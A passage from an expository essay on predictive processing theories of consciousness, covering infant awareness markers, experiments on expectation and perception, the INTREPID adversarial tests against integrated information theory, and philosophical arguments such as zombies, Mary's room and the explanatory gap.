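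A late brain response in a fetus or infant may not indicate awareness. Adults typically produce the P3b when they attend to the series or count the rare ones, and researchers cannot instruct a fetus to do either. The sleepers' early response to familiar series and the results from coma patients suggest that a brain can register a global pattern without awareness. A late response in an infant also may not be a P3b, since infants' brain responses are generally slow.

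Local mismatch responses are even weaker evidence of experience. Rambosson and colleagues report them in newborns and fetuses, but some form of them can also occur in adults who are asleep or in a vegetative state. They may also come from adaptation.

Tim Bayne and colleagues, who include Moser, nevertheless argued in 2023 that consciousness probably begins around birth, and perhaps in late pregnancy. They rely on several markers together, including responses to global patterns, brain networks in newborns that resemble those of conscious adults, and signs that young infants combine sight and sound. They also cite evidence that infants of about five months, like adults, tend to miss the second of two pictures when it follows the first too quickly.

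Each of these markers can mislead too. Similar networks persist in anaesthetised monkeys, so their presence doesn't establish awareness. The brain might combine the senses unconsciously. Missing a second picture shows that an infant can process only so much at once, and a system without experience could have the same limit. Bayne and colleagues can answer that it would be a strange coincidence for so many markers to appear early if infants felt nothing. That answer has some force, but general growth of the brain's connections could produce several of the markers at once, and researchers validated most of them on adults who could say what they perceived.

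In 2003 the psychologists Josef Perner and Zoltan Dienes tentatively put the start of experience much later, between 12 and 15 months of age, give or take three months. They did so partly because they thought a conscious creature must be able to represent its own mental states. Their estimate depends on that theory as much as Bayne's depends on his markers. Solms would object to both approaches because he locates feeling in the brainstem, where these cortical markers would not detect it.

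Sleep could help test the markers in infants, as it did in adults. The newborns in Xiao and colleagues' study were asleep when their visual cortex responded to a sound that had previously come with light. In an adult, that response would be a good candidate for prediction without awareness of the stimulus. But newborns spend much of their sleep in an active state that resembles REM, and nobody knows whether they experience anything in it. Researchers could play the five-tone series to the same newborns awake, in active sleep and in quiet sleep. If the response to a global violation appeared only when they were awake, it would behave as the adult marker does. If it also appeared in quiet sleep, it would be a poor sign of awareness at that age.

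## Whether changing predictions changes experience

If experience follows the brain's predictions, researchers should be able to change what people experience by changing what they expect, without changing their sensory input. Several experiments have tried this, but they are hard to interpret because expectations can also change what people report and how quickly they report it.

### Expected pictures appear sooner

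In 2015 Yair Pinto, Anil Seth and colleagues tested this with continuous flash suppression, in which changing patterns shown to one eye hide a picture shown to the other. Before each trial, participants read the word "face" or "house", which usually matched the coming picture. The picture then grew stronger while the patterns faded, until the participant could see the picture.

Predictive processing could mean that people become conscious of whatever confirms a prediction, or of whatever violates one. Pinto's team tested these readings by comparing how soon people saw expected and unexpected pictures. In four experiments, people saw the expected pictures sooner, which is consistent with the first reading. In *Being You*, Seth puts the difference at about a tenth of a second.

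A person might respond a tenth of a second sooner because she sees the picture sooner or because she needs less evidence to respond. Suppose evidence for the picture builds up at 10 units a second, and she normally presses the button when it reaches 20 units, after 2 seconds. An expectation might start the evidence at 1 unit instead of 0, so that she sees the picture sooner. Or it might make her willing to respond at 19 units, so that she reports a fainter glimpse. Either way, she presses after 1.9 seconds. Asking where the picture is, instead of what it is, removes a simple bias towards one answer, but she could still accept a fainter glimpse when it fits the cue.

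The word "face" may also lead people to attend to face-like features. In predictive processing, attention raises the precision assigned to prediction errors, which is a different process from predicting a face. So the experiment shows that expectation speeds up reports of seeing, and probably seeing itself, but it doesn't show that what people see is the content of the prediction.

### Hearing a tone in silence

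Albert Powers, Christoph Mathys and Philip Corlett went further in 2017 by teaching people to hear a tone that wasn't there. They repeatedly showed participants a checkerboard while playing a 1,000-hertz tone adjusted to each person's hearing. They then made the tone quieter on some trials and left it out on others. Participants pressed a button to say whether they had heard the tone, and held the button down longer the more confident they were.

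The 59 participants fell into four groups, according to whether they heard voices and whether they had a psychotic illness. People in all four groups sometimes reported a tone during silence, but those who heard voices were nearly five times as likely to do so, whether or not they were ill. Powers and colleagues fitted a model of learning to the responses and concluded that the voice-hearers gave too much weight to their priors.

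An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that on a silent trial, the noise in a person's ears is three times as probable without a tone as with one. Someone who gives the tone a prior probability of 0.5 ends up at 0.25 and reports no tone. For someone whose prior is 0.9, the evidence cuts the odds of a tone from 9:1 to 3:1, so she ends up at 0.75 and reports one.

The calculation is the same whether a listener hears a tone or merely concludes that there must have been one. Psychologists often separate a person's sensitivity to a signal from her general readiness to say yes. That separation doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a strong prior that made her hear tones would lead her to say yes more often during silence, just as a greater readiness to say yes would.

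When participants reported a tone that wasn't there, brain scans showed activity in parts of the auditory cortex that respond to real tones. This makes it less likely that they pressed the button without hearing anything, though vividly expecting or imagining a tone might activate the same areas. Their confidence also suggests that they heard something, but it is itself a report. I think some of them probably did hear tones, because the voice-hearers already hear things that aren't there in daily life, and the task seems to bring on a small version of that experience.

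### When each eye sees something different

In binocular rivalry, what the viewer sees can switch completely, for example from a face to a house. In 2008 Jakob Hohwy, Andreas Roepstorff and Karl Friston explained this with predictive coding.

On their account, the brain considers at least three hypotheses: a face, a house, or a blend of both. The blend would explain the input to both eyes, but its prior is low because faces and houses don't occupy the same place. Suppose the blend has a prior of 0.001 and the other two share the rest equally. Suppose also that the input has a probability of 0.9 if there is a blend, and 0.01 if there is only a face or only a house. Although the blend fits the input best, its posterior is then about 0.08, compared with about 0.46 each for the face and the house.

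This explains why people see one picture at a time, but not why they switch between the two. Hohwy and colleagues add that while people see the face, the brain's predictions don't account for the input from the house, and the resulting errors continue until the brain abandons the face hypothesis. An older explanation, which doesn't involve predictions, is that the neurons for the two pictures inhibit each other and the dominant ones gradually tire. The two explanations are compatible, since this tiring could be how the brain abandons a hypothesis.

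Evidence on how expectation affects binocular rivalry is mixed. In 2011 Rachel Denison and colleagues showed people a grating that turned in regular steps, then gave each eye a different grating. People tended to first see the grating that continued the rotation. In 2016 Denison's group taught people arbitrary sequences of natural pictures, and the participants tended to see the unexpected picture instead. Predictive processing could explain both results if the brain favours likely hypotheses in one case and informative input in the other, but the theory would then have to specify in advance which will happen.

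During rivalry, researchers can also measure perception without asking for a report. When the two eyes receive patterns drifting in different directions, they involuntarily follow the pattern the viewer currently perceives. In 2015 Svenja Marx and Wolfgang Einhäuser used these eye movements to show that rewarding people for one percept made it dominate more of the time. Reward therefore changed more than people's reports, though it may have done so by directing their attention.

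Supporters of active inference make a more specific forecast, that reward should break one of the laws Willem Levelt described in the 1960s. These laws relate how long each picture dominates to how strong the two pictures are. For example, one law says that the percept switches more often when both pictures are stronger. If people direct their attention by expected free energy, what they see should depend on their preferences as well as on the strength of the pictures. Nobody has yet tested this. A positive result would be hard to explain by mutual inhibition alone, but a theory in which reward just attracts attention might explain it too.

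### Does the cortex signal errors?

None of these experiments shows how the brain uses expectations. According to predictive coding, some neurons signal prediction errors, and the best-known evidence for this comes from mice. In 2012 Georg Keller and colleagues had mice run through a virtual tunnel whose walls moved past as the mice ran. When the walls suddenly stopped while a mouse was still running, some neurons in its primary visual cortex fired strongly. This looks like an error signal, because a running mouse would expect the walls to keep moving.

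Tomaso Muzzu and Aman Saleem questioned that interpretation in 2021. They showed mice drifting gratings that stopped unexpectedly and moved independently of the animals' running. Neurons still responded to the stops, and more strongly when the mouse was running. These neurons also tended to respond best to slow movement. A neuron that responds best to slow movement and becomes more active during running would fire when the tunnel stopped, without comparing anything with a prediction.

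Adaptation is another alternative explanation, as it was in the sleep experiments. Jacob Westerberg, Alexander Maier, André Bastos and colleagues separated it from expectation in a large study first posted in 2024. They recorded from many areas of the cortex at once in mice and monkeys, using a visual version of the five-tone test. The animals repeatedly saw three identical gratings followed by a different one, until they should have expected the change. Occasionally the fourth grating matched the first three.

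| Last grating | If neurons signal errors | If neurons adapt to repetition | What visual areas did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different, as usual | Weak response | Strong response | Strong response |
| Same, unexpectedly | Strong response | Weak response | Little or no extra response |

Only higher areas of the cortex responded clearly to the unexpected repetition. This is a serious problem for the standard view that errors begin at low levels and travel upwards. But other evidence suggests that visual cortex can learn what to expect. In 2011, Travis Meyer and Carl Olson trained monkeys for weeks on pairs of pictures. Neurons in a high-level visual area then responded more strongly to a picture when it followed the wrong partner. Each picture was equally familiar, so adaptation to repetition can't explain the difference.

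Expectations can also reach early visual areas without producing obvious errors there. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of many labs, reported recordings from mice that had to indicate whether a grating was on the left or the right. The probability that it would be on the left alternated between 0.2 and 0.8 across blocks of trials. The mice learned this, and the researchers could decode each animal's current expectation from at least 20 to 30% of brain regions, including the primary visual cortex. This supports the broad claim that the brain combines expectations with sensory input at many levels, but it doesn't establish whether any neuron subtracts one from the other.

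Rosa Cao would doubt that finding the subtraction could settle the matter. The endstopped cells that Rao and Ballard modelled respond only weakly to a long bar. Suppose one of them receives 10 units of excitation from the bar and 8 of inhibition from neurons that respond to the rest of it, which leaves 2. A supporter of predictive coding calls the 8 a prediction and the 2 an error. A traditional physiologist calls the 8 context and the 2 a signal of a feature, the end of a bar. They agree about every connection and every spike, so no recording could show that one label is right and the other wrong.

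Some versions of predictive coding remain testable despite Cao's argument. A version that requires separate cells for estimates and errors, or responses that grow with surprise, can fail a test, as the grating experiment shows. But her argument weakens the inference from "this neuron's response depends on context" to "this neuron signals a prediction error". It also affects Seth's claim that people experience the content of the brain's predictions. If the same signal can equally well count as context, he needs to identify that content by what the whole system infers, because labeling a single signal a prediction won't identify it.

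### A theory that starts from experience

The largest current attempt to test predictive theories of consciousness is INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories design experiments together and commit to their predictions in advance. INTREPID compares active inference and Pennartz's neurorepresentationalism with integrated information theory. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funds the project, says in *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025) that the theorists may not change their predictions once an experiment has started.

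In his integrated information theory, Tononi starts from features of experience, such as its unity, and asks what a physical system must be like to have experiences with those features. He concludes that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects within a system. The structure must be irreducible, meaning that dividing the system into parts would destroy some of the structure. Quantities written Φ (phi) measure how much would be lost.

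For example, suppose two switches each start on or off at random, and at every step each takes on the other's previous state. You can predict a switch's next state only from the other's current state, which gives you 1 bit of information. On one simple measure, the pair has 2 bits of integrated information, 1 for each switch. If each switch kept its own state instead, separating them would lose no information, and the measure would be 0. The theory's official measures are much more complicated, but they also compare a whole with its parts.

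The theory concerns what the parts of a system *can* do to one another, so it implies that a silent neuron contributes to the structure as long as it can fire. Similarly, a smoke alarm that is silent because there is no smoke differs from one without a battery. Predictive theories don't imply that silent neurons contribute, because a neuron that sends no signals doesn't change any beliefs.

Applying the theory to space, Tononi and Andrew Haun propose that the world looks spatially extended because neurons in the early visual cortex form a grid, each connected to its neighbours. If part of the grid is missing, the person should experience less space there. INTREPID tests this in three ways, and tests active inference in a fourth. The University of Amsterdam's *INTREPID* page groups these four tests into three main experiments, each with laboratories to replicate it.

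| Test | Integrated information theory | Neurorepresentationalism | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silencing inactive visual neurons in mice | The mouse can't place things on one side | No effect, unless the neurons had enough background activity to influence others | No such loss, but perhaps changes in speed or accuracy |
| Distances across the natural blind spot | They look shorter | No change, or slightly shorter | No change on average, but less consistent judgements |
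| Distances across a blind area after brain damage | They look shorter | No change, or slightly shorter | No change |
| Looking towards a vanished face, compared with a replay | It reappears sooner, or no difference | It reappears sooner, or no difference | It reappears sooner |

### Silencing neurons that are already silent

Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues (2025) describe the mouse experiment in *Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics*. A mouse sees two striped patches for 200 milliseconds, one on each side, and licks left or right to show which side the midpoint between them is on, so it has to compare their positions as well as detect them. The researchers use light to switch off neurons in the left primary visual cortex that don't respond to the patches. They leave a margin of about a quarter of a millimetre around the responsive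 areas to avoid disturbing the neurons there.

The theories disagree most sharply when the silenced neurons were already inactive. Takahashi and colleagues vary the background activity by changing the screen behind the patches. In pilot recordings from two mice, a grey screen left firing in the visual cortex statistically indistinguishable from zero. A black screen produced some firing, but silencing it had no significant effect on a downstream area. With a static pattern of random dots, silencing the firing reduced activity in that area.

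Integrated information theory predicts that the mouse will lose track of positions on one side under all these conditions. Neurorepresentationalism predicts this only with the random dots. Both predictions were made with high confidence, so the result could count clearly against one of the theories. But firing that is statistically indistinguishable from zero need not be zero, especially in a small sample. If silencing has an effect with the grey screen, defenders of the predictive theories could say that a few spikes were still getting through. The mouse also reports only by licking, so a wrong lick might come from a disrupted decision instead of a change in the space it sees.

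### Measuring missing space

Everyone has a blind spot in each eye where the optic nerve leaves the retina. The part of the visual cortex that corresponds to it receives no direct input from that eye. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which participants wear red and green glasses so that dots can be shown to one eye at a time. In one task, participants judge whether two dots on either side of the blind spot are closer together than two dots elsewhere. In others, they judge the size of a circle around the blind spot or the curve of a moving dot's path beside it. The plan is to test 32 people on each task.

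The design separates bias from precision. Suppose two dots are 10 degrees apart. If someone's judgements across the blind spot average 9 degrees, she perceives the space as smaller than it is, as integrated information theory predicts. If they average 10 but vary more from trial to trial, the result supports the active inference claim that the brain fills in the geometry from less information. Neurorepresentationalism allows for a small bias. Abbatecola and colleagues concede that none of the theories specifies how large an effect should be, so proponents of two of them might claim a slight shrinkage as evidence.

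Earlier experiments give the predictive theories a modest advantage. In the 1990s, Srimant Tripathy (now part of INTREPID) and colleagues measured distances across the blind spot and found little or no distortion. They were testing whether the brain stitches the edges of the blind spot together, which would have caused a large shrinkage. A smaller shrinkage remains possible.

Brain damage can remove part of the grid itself. Haun, Monai and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception*, aim to test 24 patients at each of two sites. Each patient has a blind area, or scotoma, caused by damage to the visual cortex. She will compare the distance between dots on either side of the blind area with the distance between dots in the intact part of her vision, and the researchers will adjust the second distance until the two look equal. If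 dots 9 degrees apart in the intact part match dots 10 degrees apart across the blind area, perceived space there has shrunk by 10%. Doctors have described patients who see a person as unnaturally thin when the middle of the person's body falls in the blind area, but the only direct attempt to measure such an effect involved two patients.

Haun and colleagues plan to classify each patient separately. Shrinkage in most patients would favour integrated information theory, no shrinkage in most would favour active inference, and a mixture would best fit neurorepresentationalism. This rule could mislead if the effect is small. In their simulations, an estimate based on 300 trials has a standard deviation of about 3.8%. Under the Akaike information criterion, a statistical rule they give as an example, an estimate would need to exceed roughly 5.4% to count as a shift. If every patient's space had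 shrunk by 6.3%, as integrated information theory would predict, only about six in ten would meet that threshold, and the results would look like a mixture. A category for inconclusive evidence could catch some of these patients, but comparing the average shift across patients would also help.

### Looking and being shown

One test of active inference is an illusion called motion-induced blindness, in which a still object at the edge of view disappears while a pattern rotates around it. In a simpler effect, Troxler fading, things at the edge of view fade when someone stares at one point and return when the eyes move. Parr, Corcoran and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual awareness and active inference*, suggest that the object fades because uncertainty about it builds up while the person isn't sampling it. Adapting cells may be part of the explanation, as with the images that vanish when fixed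 on the retina.

Robinson and colleagues try to keep the visual input constant and vary only whether the participant moves her eyes. She stares at a central dot while a face sits 9 degrees away, and presses a button when the face disappears. In the active condition, she then moves her eyes to where the face was. In the passive condition, she keeps her eyes still while the whole display moves, replaying an eye movement recorded earlier, so that the face crosses her retina in the same way. In both conditions, she presses again when the face reappears. They aim to test 55 participants.

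People could again be pressing sooner because they respond faster, rather than because they become aware of the face earlier. To test this, the researchers run a second version of the experiment in which they remove the face when it comes within a certain distance of the person's gaze. They adjust this distance to find how early they can remove the face and still have people notice it. Participants who report seeing a face then judge whether a picture matches it and say how confident they are. If moving their eyes also lets people recognise a face they would otherwise miss, faster responses can't be the whole explanation.

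The conditions still differ in more than eye movement. People shift their attention before they move their eyes, and may be more alert when they have something to do. The researchers measure heartbeats and pupils to allow for this. The protocol also discards any trial in which someone reports the face more than a second after the cue, which might hide an effect. If the passive condition delays awareness, this rule could remove the longest delays.

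A more basic difficulty is that active inference counts shifts of attention, and in this setting even arousal, as action. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to eliminate all active inference without making someone unconscious. They therefore test a weaker claim, that less active inference will slow changes in what people see. They state in advance that finding no difference in the time to reappearance would be strong evidence against the theory.

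By early December 2026, INTREPID had published protocols for all four tests and some pilot data, but no results from the main experiments. The blind spot team had expected to finish by the end of 2025. According to the protocol for patients with brain damage, published on 11 November 2026, data collection was advanced but still under way.

### Could the rivals both be right?

Evidence for integrated information theory would count less against active inference if systems that minimise free energy also integrate more information. Langer, van Oostrum and Ay tested this with simulated agents in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2024, revised 2026). Each agent has two sensors and four possible movements, and learns to travel around a racetrack without touching the walls. Its model of the world consists of two, three or four connected units that are each on or off. They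 trained 1,000 agents of each size for 50,000 steps.

Agents with lower free energy tended to have more integrated information, and the relationship grew stronger as the models grew larger. With four units, it was strong on the simple measure from the example of the switches but weak on the measures from the latest version of integrated information theory. Langer and colleagues conclude that minimising free energy goes with integrating information, but not necessarily with more consciousness as the theory defines it. Agents with lower free energy didn't reliably drive better either. A few predicted their input very well while stuck against a wall, as someone sitting in a dark room could.

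The agents are tiny, and calculating the official measures for much larger ones would take too much computation. The study also measures integration within the agent's model, whereas integrated information theory would assign experience based on physical causes and effects in the computer running the model, which could be organised quite differently. So although the study gives some reason to think the two theories overlap mathematically, it gives little reason to think the same systems would be conscious under both.

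### How far a success would reach

When INTREPID's results arrive, supporters of the theories it tests will have to decide how the results bear on those theories. An earlier collaboration shows why this is difficult. In 2025, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported a test of integrated information theory against global workspace theory, and the results challenged both. Integrated information theory had predicted sustained synchrony between areas at the back of the brain while someone saw a picture, but the researchers didn't find it. Because the test concerned the theory's proposal about the brain rather than its mathematical core, supporters could revise the proposal and keep the core.

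Chis-Ciure (2026), in *No Support Beyond Reach*, objects that supporters may credit the whole theory when a prediction succeeds but blame the brain area or the method of analysis when it fails. Chis-Ciure proposes that a successful prediction should support only the parts of a theory that its failure would have counted against. Before the experiment, each side would publish a table listing what each possible result would count against and what the theory's supporters have agreed to change if it occurs.

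If a theory makes a result more likely than its rival does, it must also make the absence of that result less likely. Suppose active inference gives a probability of 0.9 to the face reappearing sooner when people move their eyes, and neurorepresentationalism, which allows for either result, gives 0.5. If the face does reappear sooner, the odds in favour of active inference rise by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If it doesn't, they fall by a factor of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The experiment can therefore count more strongly against active inference than for it. The same is true of the blind spot experiment and integrated information theory if rival theories allow for a small shrinkage.

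This is one reason to combine the experiments, as Corcoran and colleagues propose, instead of declaring a winner after each. Each theory's supporters have stated how confident they are in each prediction, which a statistical model can take into account. But the combined score will still depend on which claims they would have to give up if a prediction failed. If distances across a blind area look normal, Tononi could give up the claim that early visual cortex provides the experience of space and keep the claim that experience is integrated information. By Chis-Ciure's rule, finding that the distances look shorter would then support only the claim about early visual cortex.

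Supporters may not change their minds either way. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* reports the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that such contests can still be worthwhile because they may change other people's minds.

If active inference won clearly, people would have good reason to think that choosing where to look or attend helps determine what enters experience, and when. But Robinson and colleagues themselves say that the theory doesn't specify what is sufficient to generate experience. A win for integrated information theory would be more surprising, especially if silencing neurons that were already silent changed what a mouse could see. It would show that the structure of the cortex shapes the experience of space in creatures that are already conscious. The theory's claim that experience *is* such a structure would still need further support, because a structure could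 determine how far apart two dots look without being the reason we experience anything at all.

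## Whether an account of prediction leaves feeling unexplained

Even if every INTREPID experiment favoured active inference, a critic could accept the results and still ask why choosing where to look feels like anything. Philosophers developed this objection, mostly as three arguments, before most predictive theories of consciousness existed. Each argument has premises that a predictive theorist can question.

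### Explaining what the brain does

Biologists explained the gene by finding out how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on. Someone who accepted this but complained that nobody had explained why DNA is a gene would have misunderstood the word, since doing that job is all it takes to be a gene. Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, contrasts this person with someone who accepts that scientists have explained how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports information, but complains that they haven't explained why this comes with experience. This second complaint doesn't seem to rest on a misunderstanding.

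Chalmers had in mind theories such as Baars's global workspace, and Francis Crick and Christof Koch's proposal that consciousness depends on brain rhythms of 35 to 75 cycles a second. He thought the rhythms might explain how the brain links an object's colour to its shape, but not why anyone experiences the result. Chalmers (2003), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, sets out the general argument:

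1. A physical account can tell us only about structure and function.
2. Someone could explain both of these completely and still not have explained consciousness.
3. So consciousness has no purely physical explanation.

"Structure" here means arrangement in space and time, and "function" means a causal role in producing behaviour.

The first premise fits predictive processing well. In the berry example, a prior, a reading and their variances produce an estimate of 24 millimetres, and each quantity matters only for how it affects the others and, through them, what the animal does. The same is true of expected free energy and the hyper-model. Adding a living body does not change this, because metabolism and self-repair are also physical processes with causal roles. Chalmers points out that a theory can reject functionalism for neglecting biology and still explain only functions in his broad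 sense. Seth's beast machine therefore faces the same objection as the planner of Whyte and colleagues.

Functionalists reject the second premise. *Function and Phenomenology* (1995), a reply to Chalmers, holds that certain neural functions constitute experience, so the hard problem is to find out empirically which ones do. Chalmers admits he has no proof to the contrary. He says the second premise rests on "a sort of observation", that experience is there and needs explaining, and on answers to the arguments against it. Most people would make the same observation, but a functionalist can deny it without contradiction.

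Some philosophers try to get around the second premise by explaining representation in terms of function, and then experience as a kind of representation. Chalmers replies that "representation" has two meanings. A fruit-sorting machine represents red in the sense that it puts red fruit in the right box. A person also represents red in the sense that something looks red to her. An account of functions explains representation in the first sense, but only the second involves experience.

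Predictive theories are especially prone to this ambiguity because technical terms in their equations, such as "belief" and "surprise", are also words for states of mind. A reader told that the brain believes there is a berry, and is surprised when it turns out to be a bead, can easily feel that the theory has already introduced a subject of experience.

Wiese and Friston hope that identifying the computations a brain area performs will help explain why consciousness accompanies its activity. That would help only if we already knew why consciousness accompanies those computations. Chalmers raised the same objection to Crick and Koch, whose theory assumed a link between binding and experience and so could not explain it.

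### A twin who predicts and feels nothing

Many materialists, who think consciousness is entirely physical, would say they don't know whether a silicon copy of a woman's brain would feel anything, even if it made all her predictions with the same errors and precisions. If the copy could do this and feel nothing, prediction isn't enough for experience. Materialism could still be true, because living neurons might supply what the silicon lacks.

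Now imagine a copy that matches her atom for atom and still feels nothing. Philosophers call such a creature a zombie. It would see a 24-millimetre berry in good light and a smaller one at dusk, in the sense that it would form those estimates and report them, but nothing would appear to it. Hardly anyone thinks zombies exist. Chalmers argues from the claim that they make sense:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
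2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible, meaning that there could have been a world containing them, perhaps with different laws of nature.
3. If they are metaphysically possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. So consciousness is not physical.

People can easily misjudge what they have conceived. Someone who has never seen Euclid's proof may think he can imagine a largest prime number, although the idea contains a contradiction. Chalmers therefore takes the first premise, which many people find obvious, to mean that even a perfect reasoner would find no contradiction in a zombie. This makes the step from conceivability to possibility more plausible, but it also makes it harder to know whether the first premise is true, because none of us is a perfect reasoner and nobody has a complete description of a brain to check.

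Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020), in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, suggest that people who think they are imagining an exact duplicate without experience are imagining something slightly different. They compare consciousness to a heap of sand. A heap needs only enough sand, but someone might conclude that it needs an extra ingredient, because three grains are not a heap and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. Likewise, enough structure might make an unconscious system conscious, even though adding a little never seems to.

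The heap comparison is a good warning against trusting intuitions about small steps. But once someone knows where every grain lies, the only thing left to learn about whether there is a heap is how people use the word. Zombies are puzzling because even a complete physical description of a creature seems to leave open whether it has experience. The comparison also implies that in borderline cases there is no definite answer to whether a creature feels anything, which is harder to accept than a borderline heap.

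Critics attack the second premise with the example of water. People can apparently conceive of water that isn't H₂O, but if water is H₂O, such water is impossible. So conceivability seems to be a poor guide to possibility. Chalmers answers that these people are conceiving of something possible, a world whose rivers contain some other clear, drinkable liquid, and their only mistake is to call that liquid water. The philosopher Saul Kripke had argued that this kind of redescription doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain.

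A materialist can still hold that zombies are conceivable but impossible. She then has to accept an impossibility that no amount of physical information would reveal, unlike the impossibility of water without H2O. Chalmers thinks we have no reason to believe in such impossibilities. She can reply that the relation between brains and experience may be unusual. Both sides agree that it *seems* unusual, and the argument doesn't establish which side describes it correctly.

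### The scientist who has never seen red

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. In terms of predictive processing, she knows every prediction, error and precision in the brain of someone looking at a red berry. When she leaves the room and sees one herself, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she already knew every physical fact and has now learned a further fact, then some facts are not physical.

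Chalmers mentions a real person in roughly Mary's position, the Norwegian vision scientist Knut Nordby. Nordby studied the physiology of colour but couldn't see any, because his retinas had no working cones, the cells needed for colour vision.

Predictive processing explains part of Mary's difficulty. Reading black letters leads her brain to form hypotheses about wavelengths and neurons, but it doesn't make her visual system form the hypothesis it would form in front of a red surface. Similarly, a doctor who reads everything about fever doesn't get a fever. But the doctor isn't missing any knowledge about fever, whereas Mary does seem to be missing knowledge about red. Explaining why she has never been in the state of seeing red doesn't explain why she couldn't know what that state is like.

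Some materialists say that Mary gains only abilities, such as recognising and imagining red. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin devised a case that makes this hard to accept. Suppose Mary first moves to a room full of unlabelled coloured patches. She can now recognise and imagine several colours, but she doesn't know which one other people see when they look at ripe berries. When someone shows her a berry, she finds out. What she learns seems to be information, since she could have guessed it wrongly.

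Others accept that Mary gains knowledge but say that she comes to know an old fact in a new way. Someone who knows that a meeting starts at noon may still learn something on realising that it starts *now*, although it is the same event. This shows that a person can gain knowledge without learning of a further fact about the world. Whether Mary's case is like this depends on how she thinks about red, which the reply about phenomenal concepts tries to explain. Jackson later gave up his argument and came to think that people are mistaken when they judge that Mary learns a new fact.

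### Why red doesn't feel like a sound

The philosopher Joseph Levine introduced the term "explanatory gap" in 1983. Once chemists have described how water molecules move when heated, we can understand why water boils. If neuroscientists say that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres, we still don't understand why the firing hurts. Levine argued that this is a gap in explanation, and he didn't conclude that pain is non-physical.

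In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) divides the gap into two questions: why there is any experience, and why there are these particular experiences. A predictive theorist could fail to answer the first and still make progress on the second, for example by explaining why a prediction about a berry feels like seeing red rather than hearing middle C.

She could begin with how experiences within each sense relate to one another. Hues form a circle, with orange between red and yellow and purple between red and blue, while pitches run from low to high. A visual hypothesis predicts that the red patch will move if the eyes do and vanish if they close, whereas a note continues when the eyes close and changes only slightly when the head turns. Swapping colours for notes would break some of these relations, so the difference in structure explains much of why seeing a berry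 isn't like hearing a piano.

An experiment on ferrets supports the idea that such relations matter more than the tissue involved. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur described ferrets in which surgeons had redirected signals from the eye to the hearing areas of one half of the brain soon after birth. The ferrets had learned, using the normal half, to go to one spout when they saw a light and another when they heard a sound. When signals from a light reached only the rewired half, they generally went to the spout for lights. They therefore treated signals in their auditory cortex as visual, although they couldn't report what the light was like.

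The relations between experiences may not settle what those experiences are like. If red, yellow, green and blue sit in that order at the quarter points of a circle, swapping red with green leaves every distance the same, because both are a quarter turn from yellow and from blue. Two people could then have opposite experiences of red berries and green leaves while agreeing about which colours look alike. Real colours are less symmetrical, since people can distinguish more shades between some hues than between others, so a swap might show up in their judgements. But even if the real colours fit together in only one way, we would know only which experience occupies which position, not why occupying that position feels as it does.

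Chalmers accepts that facts about processing can explain the structure of experience, including relations between colours, but says that such explanations take the existence of experience for granted. A predictive theorist can agree, as Hohwy and Seth do, and claim only to explain why experiences differ. Or she can hold that a quality is nothing more than its place in a complete set of relations to other qualities, movements and needs. This would answer the question about red, but she needs an argument that these relations leave nothing out. The claim that they leave nothing out is also the second premise of the first argument.

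### "It just is"

Perhaps experience is identical to a predictive process rather than produced by one. Asking why the process feels like something would then be like asking why Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens. A biographer can explain why he used two names and how people found out, but not why he is identical to himself.

There is a serious argument that feelings are physical processes in the brain, and it doesn't depend on anyone finding that identity intuitive. When someone burns her hand and says "that hurts", the pain presumably helps cause the remark. Neuroscientists expect to find physical causes in her brain that fully account for the remark. If the pain were something separate from those causes, it would contribute nothing to the remark, so it makes sense to suppose that the pain is one of them.

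Chalmers accepts that people discovered by experiment that water is H₂O, but he thinks that someone with a complete physical description of the world could deduce it by finding which substance fills the rivers and quenches thirst. Nobody could deduce in this way that a precise posterior is an experience of red. The identity between the posterior and the experience would therefore have to be a basic principle of the theory. In the rest of science, basic principles are fundamental laws linking different things, and Chalmers says that calling this one an identity is "more akin to theft than to honest toil".

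The philosopher David Papineau, who holds that experiences are identical to physical processes, thinks Chalmers has misdiagnosed the explanatory gap. As Papineau describes him, Chalmers attributes the gap to our inability to derive facts about experience from physical facts. Papineau argues that people accept plenty of identities they can't derive, and suspects that this one bothers them because they never fully believe it. Someone who half-believes that pain is separate from any physical process will ask how the brain produces it. This may well be part of why people see a gap, but Chalmers can reply that they find the identity hard to believe because nothing in the physical description supports it.

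The argument from causes gives some reason to believe that experience is identical to a physical process, but it doesn't make clear why the identity holds. A predictive theorist could accept that and still have a good theory, though it would contain a principle she couldn't explain. Chalmers also accepts unexplained principles. He proposes treating experience as fundamental, with laws connecting it to physical processes, as nineteenth-century physicists did with electric charge when mechanical explanations of electromagnetism failed. His principles and the predictive theorist's might be similar, but the two would disagree about whether experience is identical to a physical process or a separate thing connected to it by laws.

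### Two ways of thinking about the same state

Defenders of the identity still have to explain why it seems so unlikely. Many of them appeal to phenomenal concepts, the concepts people use when they think about an experience by having it or imagining it. Brian Loar compared these to the ability to recognise a kind of cactus on sight. A hiker who recognises the cactus but knows no botany and a botanist who knows it only from a textbook may not realise they are thinking about the same species. Papineau compares a phenomenal concept to a quotation, because a person uses an example of the state to think about that state.

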